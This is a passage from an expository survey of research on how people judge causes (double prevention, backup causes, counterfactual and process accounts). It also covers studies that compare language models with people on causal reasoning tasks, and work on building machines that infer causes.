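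Carol might have received more credit just because she wanted the music. In a follow-up with 239 people, both women wanted it in both versions, but in one the plan made them so nervous that Alice lost hold of the ball and Carol stumbled onto the cord. Carol and her counterpart in the pens story had a mean rating of 4.59 when they acted as planned and 3.88 when nerves caused their actions. For Alice and her counterpart, the means were 4.94 and 4.75. This fits Lombrozo's proposal, but the effect came almost entirely from the pens story. In the stereo story, Alice's mean rating was 0.60 points higher than Carol's in one version and 0.64 points higher in the other.

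Another 192 participants judged substances rather than people, so blame was unlikely to affect their answers. In one story, a shrimp eats plankton containing a chemical that makes its skin reflect ultraviolet light. A second food would neutralise the chemical, but a third food, the double preventer, stops the second from doing so. Participants gave the third food more credit when reflecting the light helped the shrimp to control its temperature than when the reflection was a side effect. They still preferred direct causes when the effect had a purpose, though. Across all the stories of this kind, the direct cause had an average rating of 5.43 and the double preventer 3.96.

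Lombrozo used pre-emption to check whether intending a result raises the rating of any doubtful cause. Alice and Carol now both throw balls at the button, and Alice's hits it first. The 64 participants gave the ball that hit first a mean rating of 5.61 and the backup 2.28, and intending the result did not reliably raise the backup's rating. Lombrozo then asked 32 other people whether the outcome "depended on" the person whose ball hit first. Twenty thought it appropriate to say so, even though the backup would have brought about the same result. Eighteen accepted that the outcome would have happened a bit differently without that person, and only five rejected both statements. People's ordinary idea of dependence is evidently broader than the simple test of whether the outcome would have happened without the cause.

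Lombrozo herself offers an alternative to pluralism called exportable dependence. On this view, people have one concept of cause, based on dependence, but give a cause more credit when the dependence would also hold in other circumstances, because knowing about such dependence is more useful for predicting and controlling events. Physical contact usually works more reliably than double prevention, and a deliberate act more reliably than an accident. For example, if Carol had been acting deliberately and her foot could not reach the cord, she might have grabbed Bob's arm instead.

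### Holding chosen facts fixed

The repair for backup causes in which the reasoner holds some facts fixed goes back to a definition that Halpern and Pearl proposed in 2001. In a simpler version that Halpern published later, X = x is a cause of an effect if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and the effect both happened.
2. For some other value x′ and some set of other variables W, the effect would not have happened under do(X = x′, W = w), where w is the value W actually had.
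3. X = x contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the second condition.

For Suzy and Billy, the equations are:

- Suzy's rock hits = Suzy throws
- Billy's rock hits = Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit
- Bottle breaks = Suzy's rock hits or Billy's rock hits

Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If the reasoner holds that fact fixed and removes Suzy's throw, neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. If the reasoner removes Billy's throw instead, Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle whichever facts are held fixed, so his throw was not a cause. People also judge that Suzy's throw was a cause and Billy's was not.

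The definition gives these answers only because the model has a variable for each rock hitting the bottle. If the model had variables for just the two throws and the bottle, the definition would treat Suzy and Billy alike. A process theorist can therefore object that the answers depend on contact and that the counterfactual adds little. The reasoner also has to imagine a strange situation in which Billy throws, nothing is in the way and his rock still misses. The definition provides a standard for the right answer, but other evidence is needed to show that people imagine such a situation. It also doesn't explain judgements about the spilled bottle, because it counts both Mike and Peter as causes.

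Another reply is to use several contrasts at once. Suzy's throw made no difference to whether the bottle broke, but it affected when and how, which makes it a how-cause in the counterfactual simulation model. On its own, this contrast counts too many events as causes. A doctor who keeps a patient alive for another week changes the time of her death, but few people would say that he caused her death.

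A comparison across many imagined situations best explains the spilled-bottle case. The bottle never spills unless Mike knocks it, but it can spill without Peter's help, because in some of those situations Jack does not try to catch it. Mike therefore makes more of a difference than Peter on average.

### The order of events

Thanawala and Erb (2024), in *Revisiting causal pluralism*, challenged Lombrozo's evidence. The conference version reported two experiments, with 400 and 450 people, in which acting intentionally raised the ratings of both the direct cause and the double preventer, whereas Lombrozo's account predicts an effect mainly on the double preventer. In later experiments, Thanawala and Erb found that an accidental double preventer could be rated higher than an intentional direct cause if the characters acted in a different order.

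In one of their stories, Anna puts a package on a conveyor belt at a shipping facility. Brad turns on a scanner that would block the package for lacking the right label. Clara unplugs the scanner, and the package arrives. People gave Clara more credit than Anna when Clara acted last, and less credit than Anna when Anna or Brad acted last.

Thanawala and Erb took this as evidence that people consider how the process unfolds. For example, if Clara unplugs the scanner before a package is on the belt, the scanner may never seem like a threat. Thanawala and Erb also asked participants whether the package would have arrived without Anna. Participants overwhelmingly said no, even when they gave her low causal ratings, which suggests that they did not base their ratings on that counterfactual.

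*A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios* (Quillien, O'Neill and Henne, 2025) derives the same pattern from the alternatives that people tend to imagine. Previous research had found that people more readily imagine changes to recent events than to earlier ones. The paper therefore gives the effect-size model a separate stability parameter for the first, second and third event, with best-fitting values of 0.92, 0.71 and 0.17. The model also requires the usual probability of each action, with best-fitting values of 0.87 for Anna, 0.09 for Brad and 0.68 for Clara.

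If Brad acts last, he turns on the scanner in only 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.09, or 24%, of the imagined situations. In the rest, Clara's action does not affect whether the package arrives. If he acts first, he turns it on in 93% of them, and the package usually cannot arrive without her help. The table shows how strongly each woman's action correlates with the package's arrival when the model uses these values.

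| Order of events | Anna | Clara | Whom people favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brad, Anna, Clara | 0.32 | 0.88 | Clara |
| Anna, Brad, Clara | 0.20 | 0.80 | Clara |
| Brad, Clara, Anna | 0.73 | 0.62 | Anna |
| Anna, Clara, Brad | 0.56 | 0.39 | Anna |

This also explains Anna's low ratings. The package never arrives unless she acts, but when Clara acts last, it often fails to arrive even if Anna has acted, so Anna's action poorly predicts whether it arrives.

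The model's predictions correlated at 0.88 with the eight mean ratings. The correlation fell to 0.64 for a version in which people could not favour changes to recent events, and to 0.81 for one in which people gave recent events extra credit. The second version also wrongly favoured Clara when Brad acted last, but the full model beat it by only about 1.5 standard errors on a score that penalises extra parameters. The low probability for Brad was also estimated from these ratings. Quillien and colleagues suggest that people imagine the facility working as it should, with packages getting through, but they had no separate evidence for this.

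The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests, and neither account needs two concepts of cause. Thanawala and Erb allow that the order of events may guide which possibilities people consider, and Quillien and colleagues accept that information about the process affects causal judgements in this way. They differ over whether people represent a relation between the scanner and the package, in which one threatens the other, or separate events that might each have gone differently.

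### Causes as lists of possibilities

The theory of mental models offers a third view, in which causal claims are about which combinations of events are possible, rather than about forces or degrees of difference-making. In *Naive causality*, Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird propose that "A causes B" means that three things are possible: both happen, B happens without A, or neither happens. The claim therefore rules out only A without B, whereas "A prevents B" rules out only A with B.

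Ruth Byrne has extended the theory to counterfactuals, which she thinks bring two possibilities to mind. In *Imaginative Thought* she argues that imagined possibilities drive causal explanations, even though their content can differ greatly from that of the explanations. When people reflect on a past event, they offer about twice as many causal explanations as counterfactuals, which fits her view that counterfactuals take more effort.

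This theory can account for backup causes, because it takes "causes" to allow the effect to happen without the cause. Suzy's throw can cause the bottle to break even though it would have broken anyway. But the same three possibilities hold for Billy's throw, so they do not explain why people pick Suzy's throw as the cause.

Double prevention is a more direct test. If A prevents B and B prevents C, every combination of A and C remains possible, so nothing strictly follows about how A and C are related. With further assumptions about how people combine possibilities, the theory predicts that people will say A prevents C. Most of Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird's participants did. In a 2007 study by Barbey and Wolff, most people instead chose "causes" or "allows". Lombrozo's ratings also count against the prediction. In her first experiment, double preventers received a mean rating of 4.66 for causing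 the outcome, compared with 1.41 for people like Bob, who tried to prevent it. She adds that it is unclear how the theory could explain the effect of intentions.

### Can the counterfactual account fail?

A theorist can explain almost any set of ratings afterwards by choosing which facts to hold fixed, how finely to describe the outcome and which alternatives people are assumed to think of. Such an account can be refuted only if it predicts something new.

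O'Neill, Henne and colleagues tested such a prediction in *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention*. Peter's push makes a difference only if Jack tries to catch the bottle, so the more readily people imagine Jack trying, the more credit they should give Peter. In the first experiment, with 626 people, Peter pushed Jack deliberately. Jack was either a skilled juggler with the bottle in easy reach or a slow man who could hardly reach it. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants rated Mike above Peter by 0.09 with the juggler (0.69 against 0.60) and by 0.27 with the slow man (0.80 against 0.53). This fits the prediction, but participants may have doubted that the slow man would have caught the bottle, in which case even the simple test would give Peter less credit.

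The second experiment used five new stories and 2,086 people. In one story, James is always tired after a morning of paperwork unless he drinks coffee. A barista secretly gives him decaffeinated coffee, and he gets tired. People who read that James drank coffee every day rated the barista (the double preventer) as more of a cause of his tiredness than the paperwork (the direct cause). Across the five stories, when the thing that could have prevented the outcome was usual, the mean ratings were 0.82 for the double preventer and 0.67 for the direct cause. When it was unusual, they were 0.71 and 0.73. The double preventer was not rated higher than the direct cause in the allergy story, even when prevention was usual, but it was rated higher in both versions of the lactose story.

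A process theory has the same difficulty with these results as with the pinball flipper that the ball never reached. The direction of the effect is better evidence than the fit of the models. O'Neill and colleagues let each event's probability differ between stories, so each model had 22 adjustable values for 20 average ratings. They acknowledge that this probably inflated the fit.

The individual models can fail. If Suzy and Billy throw at the same moment and are equally likely to throw, their throws correlate equally with the bottle breaking. The effect-size model then assigns them equal credit, although people credit only Suzy. Halpern and Pearl's definition handles Suzy and Billy correctly but cannot explain why Mike gets more credit than Peter. The account looks impossible to refute mainly when its defenders switch models between cases. Researchers could test it more fairly by fixing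 one rule in advance and asking one group of people which alternatives come to mind for Suzy's throw, Peter's push and Clara's unplugging. They could then use those answers in place of the adjustable values to predict another group's causal ratings.

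## Language models given the same tests as people

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Researchers can give it the instructions from a psychology experiment, ask for the same ratings and compare its answers with people's. They can also check whether its answers are correct, since a model that matches people will repeat their systematic mistakes. For example, people explain away less than the causal structure requires, so a model that did the same would match them but be less correct than one that explained away as much as it should.

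Two benchmarks from 2023 each used one of these standards. Jin and colleagues' CLadder contains 10,000 questions about observations, interventions and counterfactuals. The questions supply the necessary probabilities, so each has a correct answer, but solving them takes college-level statistics, so they are hard to give to ordinary participants. Nie and colleagues' MoCa took stories from published experiments on causal and moral judgement and compared models' answers with people's. Newer models' answers matched people's more closely, but factors such as whether someone had broken a norm affected them differently. Later studies have used tasks simple enough for both people and models, and have looked for particular patterns of reasoning as well as overall agreement.

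### Two causes with a common effect

In 2017, 48 students at New York University read about common-effect networks in economics, weather or society, such as one in which high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. The students rated from 0 to 100 how likely one variable was, given the state of others. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) put the same 11 questions to four models. Some questions were about the effect, given its causes, and others were about one cause when the effect was present, absent or unknown.

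Nobody told the students or the models how strong the links were, so no single number is correct. But the network constrains the pattern of answers. The causes should be independent when the effect is unknown. When the effect is present, learning that one cause is present should make the other less likely (explaining away).

| | Correlation with people | Treated the causes as independent | Lowered one cause when the other was present | Raised one cause when the other was absent |
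|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | no | weakly | weakly |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.76 | yes | yes | barely |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.68 | yes | no | strongly |
| GPT-4o | 0.66 | yes | weakly | strongly |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | no | no | barely |

Gemini adjusted its estimate more than people did when the other cause was present, and GPT-4o and Claude adjusted theirs more than people did when it was absent, but no model got both cases fully right. Claude had the second-highest correlation with people even though it failed to explain away when the other cause was present. A correlation over all 11 questions can be high despite such a failure, because a model gains much of its score by judging that causes make their effects more likely, which even GPT-3.5 did.

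Dettki and colleagues also fitted a causal network to each set of answers, using the link strengths that fit best. The network's predictions correlated at about 0.88 with the answers of Gemini and GPT-4o, 0.83 with Claude's and 0.77 with people's. They then fitted the mutation sampler, which matched people's answers best with about four steps and those of Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude with between 26 and 44, enough to remove most of the bias that the sampler predicts for people.

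People and models were not tested in exactly the same way. People answered with a slider that started at 50, which may have kept their ratings closer to the middle, whereas the models gave a number as text.

### Stricter rules than people use

All four of those models are now old. Dettki (2025), in *Reasoning Strategies and Robustness in Language Models*, gave the questions to more than 20 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the models answered with only a number, the correlation between their answers and people's ranged from 0.34 to 0.85. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were at the top of this range, which may be about as high as the variation in people's own answers allows. Asking the models to reason step by step helped the weaker ones most, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's correlation from 0.34 to 0.85.

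But the models that best matched people did not share their typical errors. On average, people rated one cause about 10 points higher when the other was absent than when it was present. Most models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed a larger difference, and most treated the causes as independent. GPT-3.5 did not treat them as independent, however the question was worded. A model can therefore rank the 11 situations much as people do and still follow the rules of causal networks more closely.

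A larger difference is not always more correct, though. The thesis describes each set of answers with this equation:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m)ᵏ

Here k is the number of causes present, m is the chance that a cause produces the effect, and b is the chance that something unmentioned does. The full version lets the two causes differ in strength. The fitted value of m − b was about 0.45 for people and close to 1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered as if the stated causes always produced the effect and nothing else could.

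Suppose each cause is present half the time. If m is 1 and b is 0, an effect without the second cause makes the first certain. If the second cause is there, the first stays at 50%, so the difference is 50 points. Now let m be 0.65 and b be 0.20, which also gives 0.45. The correct estimates become 78% and 56%, a difference of only about 23 points. People's 10 points would still be too few, but part of the gap between people and models would come from different assumptions about the world. The instructions never said whether to consider unmentioned causes, as Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) note in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*

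Both studies also changed the wording. In one version, strings of ten random characters replaced the variable names, so that models could not use prior information about cities or religion. In another, the researchers added irrelevant sentences, such as a definition of interest rates in a problem unrelated to them. The random names made little difference. The irrelevant sentences made many models' answers less consistent and weakened explaining away, though step-by-step reasoning reversed much of this. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed in any version. Nobody gave these versions to people, so the results show how stable the models' reasoning is, but they can't show whether irrelevant text affects models more than it affects people.

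Language models reproduce some human biases. In a 2024 study by Keshmirian and colleagues, people judged the link from C to B to be stronger when A caused C (A → C → B) than when C caused both A and B, although nothing in the structure justifies the difference. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed a similar bias, but only when the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random.

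### Finding the rule by testing

Models can also choose interventions. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned the blicket detector into a text game. Each game had four or eight objects, two of which were blickets. A model moved objects on or off the machine one at a time, for up to 32 moves, and then identified the blickets. Either blicket started the machine under one rule, while the other rule required both.

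The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, did worse when the machine needed both blickets. A simple program that always made the most informative move solved every game, in about as many moves under either rule. The models did better when they received that program's observations instead of their own, so poor testing was part of their problem. But even with those observations, GPT-4o was worse at the rule that needed both blickets. Only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score.

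Adults have a similar bias. In earlier experiments, people saw evidence for one of the rules and then ambiguous evidence about new objects on the same machine. Suppose object D does nothing alone but starts the machine together with F. If one blicket is enough, only F is a blicket, but if the machine needs two, both are. After seeing evidence that the machine needed two, 4-year-olds tended to apply that rule to the new objects, while adults leaned towards the rule that one is enough. Most of the models answered like the adults, giving too little weight to the earlier evidence.

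GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models picked up the bias from text written by adults, but they did not test this. They also found that models tried fewer combinations when either blicket was enough, whereas the rule did not significantly affect how much children explored. This may not be a flaw in the models, because finding one object that works alone provides a lot of information under that rule.

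Adults seem to do better when they can choose their own tests. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave people and six models a machine with four objects. They counted an attempt as a success only if the person or model identified both the rule and the exact set of causes.

| | Machine needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
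| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules. When it succeeded under the harder rule, it used slightly fewer tests than successful adults (10.4 against 11.2). Samiei and colleagues stress that strong models still fell short of the best people, but they had picked those people for their perfect scores. The percentages for models are also less precise than they look, because each model's 24 games used only six arrangements of the objects, each played four times.

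The adults' bias depends partly on how they get their evidence. When the machine needed both causes, 69% of those who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's tests. An "adult-like" model therefore resembles adults who watched the tests more than adults in general.

This test may soon be too easy to distinguish between models. Every agent in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) solved both standard rules in every run, so the study added harder ones.

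### Stories, pictures and videos

The broadest comparison so far is *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which gave 258 experiments on everyday reasoning to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. The experiments went far beyond causal tasks and included moral and physical judgements. *CogGym* measured agreement between a model and people by R², the squared correlation between their average answers.

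| Format | Best model | One half of the human participants compared with the other |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Pictures | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

The researchers examined Gemini 3.1 Pro in detail and found that physical reasoning was its weakest topic, with a mean R² of 0.33 for pictures and 0.24 for videos. Much of the evidence that people judge causes by simulating alternatives comes from physical scenes like these. A model could fail on them because it doesn't simulate alternatives or because it can't follow the moving objects.

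The low scores could also mean that the models reason better than people. Only 11 of the experiments reported how often people were correct, and in those people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, which is not a reliable difference. Gemini's answers also tended to be more like people's in the experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. On the common-effect questions, however, models often differed from people by following the rules more closely. Whether a model's answers are better when they differ from people's therefore depends on the task. Many of the other experiments, such as those on how much blame someone deserves, have no agreed correct answer, so matching people is the only available standard.

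Fit varied widely even between experiments from the same paper. Average fit also can't show which part of the reasoning a model gets wrong. Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that responds to the mechanism in a causal task but not to what would have happened otherwise. To find such errors, researchers have to compare the conditions that the original experiment varied, as the studies of common-effect networks did.

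Averages also hide disagreement between people. A single model tends to give almost the same answer every time, so Wu and colleagues also asked models to estimate how a group of people's answers would be spread. The best estimates for text experiments differed from people's actual answers by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 between two halves of the human group. But estimating people's answers is a different task from answering the causal questions. A model can predict that people will often blame rule-breakers even if its own answers don't follow that pattern.

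Averaging across language models can hide differences between them. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models and people rated responsibility in a health-care story on a five-point scale. On responsibility for behaviour, all the models together averaged 4.43 and people averaged 4.42, but this close match is little evidence about any single model. On responsibility for disease, models built to reason before answering averaged 3.91, close to people's 3.94, while the other models averaged 3.66.

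*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) scores models in two ways on stories in which several characters contribute to an outcome. The first score is how often a model assigns exactly the same level of blame or responsibility as people do. The second is based on whether the model ranks the characters in a story in the same order as people do. A model that blames everyone too harshly would do badly on the first score but could still do well on the second.

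### Could the models have read the answers?

Most of these experiments were published before the models' training ended, so a model might remember the results. To check whether models recognised the experiments, Wu and colleagues showed them the materials, without internet access, and asked for the paper's title. Gemini 3.1 Pro named 29 of 175 exactly and Claude Opus 4.7 named 5. Models did not match people reliably better on the studies whose titles they came closest to naming.

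This makes it less likely that memory explains the overall scores, but a model could have learned a finding from reviews and textbooks without being able to name the original paper. Gemini's correlation between recognition and fit was also slightly positive (0.11), and the test cannot exclude a small effect.

Wu and colleagues also repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants. The new averages agreed with the original ones at an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so noisy data or mistakes in converting the experiments do not explain most of the gap. The replication did not test for the effects of memory, because it used the same questions.

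New material is a better safeguard against remembered answers. The training data can't contain the answer to how two random strings of characters affect a third, so a model has to use the causal statements in the problem. In the blicket games, the objects that work are also chosen afresh, so a remembered answer is useless. The general puzzle may still have been in a model's training data, and Dettki warns that developers might have trained models on nonsense versions of such problems. A stricter design would keep a familiar story but change its causal structure so that the published answer becomes wrong, and collect new human answers for comparison.

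### From right answers to a causal model

Some critics, including Willig and colleagues, call language models "causal parrots" that repeat patterns in what people have written about causes. The results with random names are evidence against the simplest version of this view, in which a model only recalls particular facts, such as the fact that cities create opportunities. But textbooks explain how common effects work in general, often with the example of an alarm that either a burglar or an earthquake can set off. A model might apply a rule it learned from such passages without working through a causal network.

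In the thesis, Dettki tested whether the answers were consistent with one another. Dettki fitted a causal network to the answers to 10 of the 11 questions and used it to predict the answer to the remaining one, repeating this for each question. The predictions had an R² of 0.94 for people, and several language models matched or exceeded this. Unrelated guesses would not produce such a result, but a learned formula could, in people as well as in language models.

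Researchers can examine a language model's internal states as well as its answers. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* pairs people's judgements with an analysis of the internal states behind the model's judgements, and labels each story for the factors that matter in theories of blame. Finding such a factor in the model's internal states would show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To show that the model uses it, researchers would have to alter the internal state and check that the judgement changes as the theory predicts.

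The common-effect questions also leave out interventions and counterfactuals, so they cannot test whether a model treats a supposition as an intervention. Waldmann and Hagmayer's chimpanzee experiment would be a good template for a fuller test, because its two groups saw identical figures but had to give different answers about injections. With new substances and new figures, a model could not succeed by remembering the result or by tracking which substances occur together.

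## Building machines that infer causes as people do

Neither a person nor a machine could have answered the questions about injecting chimpanzees from the figures alone. People who build machines to reason about causes therefore have to decide where the causal knowledge will come from, because more data of the same kind may not supply it.

### What prediction leaves open

Pearl's essay *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) uses the example of a shop. Sales records can show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, but not what would happen if the shop doubled a product's price, because customers would react to the change.

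Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved a general version of this point, the causal hierarchy theorem. It concerns Pearl's three kinds of question, about seeing, doing and imagining otherwise. For almost every structural causal model, someone who knew the answer to every question of one kind would still be unable to answer some questions of the next kind. "Almost every" means that a model picked at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

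One of their examples gives equations for the two drugs described earlier, one that does nothing and one that cures half of all patients and harms the rest. In both models, one fair coin determines whether a patient gets the treatment (X), and another determines a background factor (U). In the first model, Y = U, where Y = 1 means the patient survives. In the second, Y = U for treated patients and Y = 1 − U for untreated ones.

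| Background factor | First model, untreated | First model, treated | Second model, untreated | Second model, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | dies | dies | survives | dies |
| U = 1 | survives | survives | dies | survives |

In both models, half of patients survive with the treatment and half survive without it, so no experiment can tell the models apart. But if a patient took the treatment and died, U was 0, and without the treatment she would certainly have died under the first model and survived under the second.

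Bareinboim and colleagues also describe a third model that produces the same observations but gives a different result in an experiment. In this model, treating everyone raises survival to three-quarters, because the treatment would save a quarter of patients who ordinarily never receive it.

Despite the theorem, a learner who adds assumptions, such as a causal graph, can often predict the effects of actions from observations. Experiments can also sometimes settle counterfactuals, the top level of the hierarchy, as they do when Y always copies X. The blicket detector is similar, since a child who knows what it does with every combination of blocks also knows what it would have done without the red one. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) extends the theorem for deterministic systems by measuring how far a learner has to go beyond the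 observed data to tell apart models that predict the same observations.

The theorem's implications for language models are less clear. The theorem applies to records of the variables themselves, such as who took a drug and who survived. Text also contains reports of experiments and opinions about what would have happened otherwise, so a system that learns only to predict text is still trained on descriptions of all three kinds of answer. If it answers a counterfactual question correctly, the information must come from those descriptions or from assumptions built into the system, because correlations alone are not enough.

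### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested how much a system can learn by imitation. They trained a neural network only to predict the actions of an expert, which worked with a new causal system of five variables in each round. The expert first intervened on each variable to see what it affected, then chose the intervention that would raise a given variable the most.

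In the training rounds, D never affected E, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then tested the network in systems where D was the strongest influence on E. The network ran its own experiments, found the link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the best strategy than to simpler rules, such as following correlations or repeating whatever had given the highest value before.

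In another test with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The network experimented on just those five, even in combinations that had not appeared in training. Lampinen and colleagues also report that a language model with 70 billion parameters could apply intervention strategies to new cases after reading a few worked examples with explanations.

These results are compatible with the hierarchy theorem because the training data recorded the results of interventions. The network also had to intervene, not just observe, when the researchers tested it. By watching, it had learned a method for finding causes, which it then applied to new systems. The tests covered the effects of actions but not counterfactuals about past events.

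### What adapting to change requires

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changed conditions must have learned a causal model of its environment, however its developers trained it. They did this by showing how to reconstruct the model from the agent's choices.

Suppose an agent bets on whether a patient will recover. It knows that with probability q someone will withhold a drug from the patient, and that otherwise someone will give a cure that always works. If q is small, the agent should bet on recovery. If fewer than half of patients recover without the drug, it should change its bet once q is high enough. With r as the chance of recovery without the drug, the change comes when

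qr + (1 − q) = 1/2

An agent that changes its bet at q = 0.625 is therefore acting as if r were 0.2. By trying many such mixtures of changes, an observer can recover the whole causal graph behind the agent's reward, including its probabilities. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may lack some weak links.

The proof's assumptions are demanding. The agent has to cope with changes to every relevant variable in its environment, although it may know which change has occurred. Its decision must also not affect the environment, which excludes most robots and games. Richens and Everitt expect the proof to work without this last assumption.

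A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), finds that general agents that pursue goals over many steps must have learned what their actions lead to, but that an agent that considers only the immediate result can be optimal without this knowledge. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) continues this work with theorems about robust decisions under uncertainty.

Richens and Everitt's guarantee covers interventions but not counterfactuals. An agent could choose perfectly under every change and still be unable to say whether the dead patient would have survived, because the two models of her treatment predict the same results for every action. The guarantee also concerns what an observer could work out from an agent's choices, not necessarily how the agent makes them.

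Evidence about the second point has to come from inside the system. Richens and Everitt cite a study of a GPT model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in the model's internal states. When they altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to fit the new position, even when it was unlike any in the model's training.

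### Simulators that keep the facts

A designer can also build the causal model in from the start. The counterfactual simulation model, which includes a physics simulator, is a probabilistic program, meaning that it has random steps and repeated runs give a range of outcomes. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Humans Use Counterfactuals to Reason About Causality. Can AI?* (2024), Gerstenberg argued that machines will probably need models of this kind to think about the world as people do. But his program starts from a full description of the scene, whereas a machine given a video must first find the objects.

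CLEVRER, a set of questions about videos of colliding objects, tests both skills. A typical counterfactual question is whether two objects would still collide if a third were not there. Earlier systems tracked the objects with a neural network, removed one and simulated the scene from the first frame. Small errors in the simulation grew with every frame.

Ishay, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Think before You Simulate*, used a causal graph to decide which parts of the scene to simulate. In one video, a cyan object hits a green one at frame 30, the green one hits a blue one at frame 55, and a purple one hits the cyan one at frame 100. Removing the blue object can't affect the green one before frame 55, and the graph shows no way for this to affect the purple or cyan ones. The system therefore keeps the paths observed in the video and simulates only the green object from frame 55 onwards,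 unless a simulated object hits another. Simulating everything from the start had missed the collision at frame 100.

The table shows the percentage of counterfactual questions that each system answered correctly.

| System | Correct |
|---|---|
| NS-DR (learned simulator) | 42.2% |
| NS-DR with a simplified version of the causal graph | 78.3% |
| Aloe (neural network without a separate simulator) | 75.6% |
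| ODDN-Aloe (a later version of Aloe) | 80.1% |
| VRDP (physics engine) | 84.3% |
| VRDP with the causal graph | 87.8% |
| The same, with better tracking and a simple added simulator | 90.7% |

The counterfactual simulation model also leaves ball B on its actual path until A would have hit it. Ishay and colleagues' results suggest that this approach works well for machines as well as describing people well, at least when a machine's perception is more accurate than its simulation. The simplified version can fail because it uses only collisions that happened, so it misses cases where a freed object would hit something new and prevent a later collision.

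Ishay and colleagues also tried language models as simulators, using written descriptions of videos from another set of questions, CRAFT. The system used the graph to identify questions whose answers the removal could not affect, and answered those from what had actually happened. This raised GPT-3.5's score from about 52% to between 65% and 68%. GPT-4 gained less, going from 78% to 80% on the easier questions and from 81% to 84% on the harder ones. Both models are now old, and the smaller gain for the stronger one suggests that current models might benefit even less.

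All these scores measure whether a system correctly predicts what would have happened otherwise. None of the questions about removed objects requires the system to identify which object caused the outcome, so a high score does not show that it would pick the same causes as people.

### What a listener infers from "because"

Gerstenberg told Stanford HAI that people who get the explanation "A caused B" from a machine will take it to mean that B would not have happened without A. Suppose a bank's automated system refuses an applicant a loan and gives her income as the reason. She will probably conclude that she would have got the loan with a higher income. If her debts would have led to a refusal anyway, the explanation misleads her, even if her income alone was enough for a refusal.

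In experiments on overdetermination, however, people readily call each of two fatal shots a cause, so the bank's statement may count as true in ordinary English even though it is bad advice. Listeners also infer how common a cause is when someone cites it, so a machine that named oxygen as the cause of a forest fire could lead them to think oxygen was unusual there.

Researchers can test whether a machine's explanations support the right inferences by asking people to predict its answer to a changed question. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people yes-or-no questions with GPT-4's answers and asked them to predict its answers to related questions, first without GPT-4's explanations and then with them.

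| How the second question differed | Correct without the explanation | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| A different quantity, such as "some" for "all" | 82% | 84% |
| Extra facts | 76% | 82% |
| A related word in place of a key term | 76% | 80% |
| A changed assumption, such as a president instead of a king | 36% | 40% |
| Free variations by language models (average of three sets) | 53% | 53% |

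Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance, while mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time. Participants did worst when the second question changed an assumption, which is the closest of these changes to asking what would have happened otherwise. On those questions they did worse than a coin toss, even with the explanation. Some explanations also misled participants. One dropped a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer.

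Studies that use language models to make the predictions report larger benefits. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But a language model is a poor substitute for a human listener. In Hong and Roth's study, the model's yes-or-no predictions agreed with people's only about 60% of the time.

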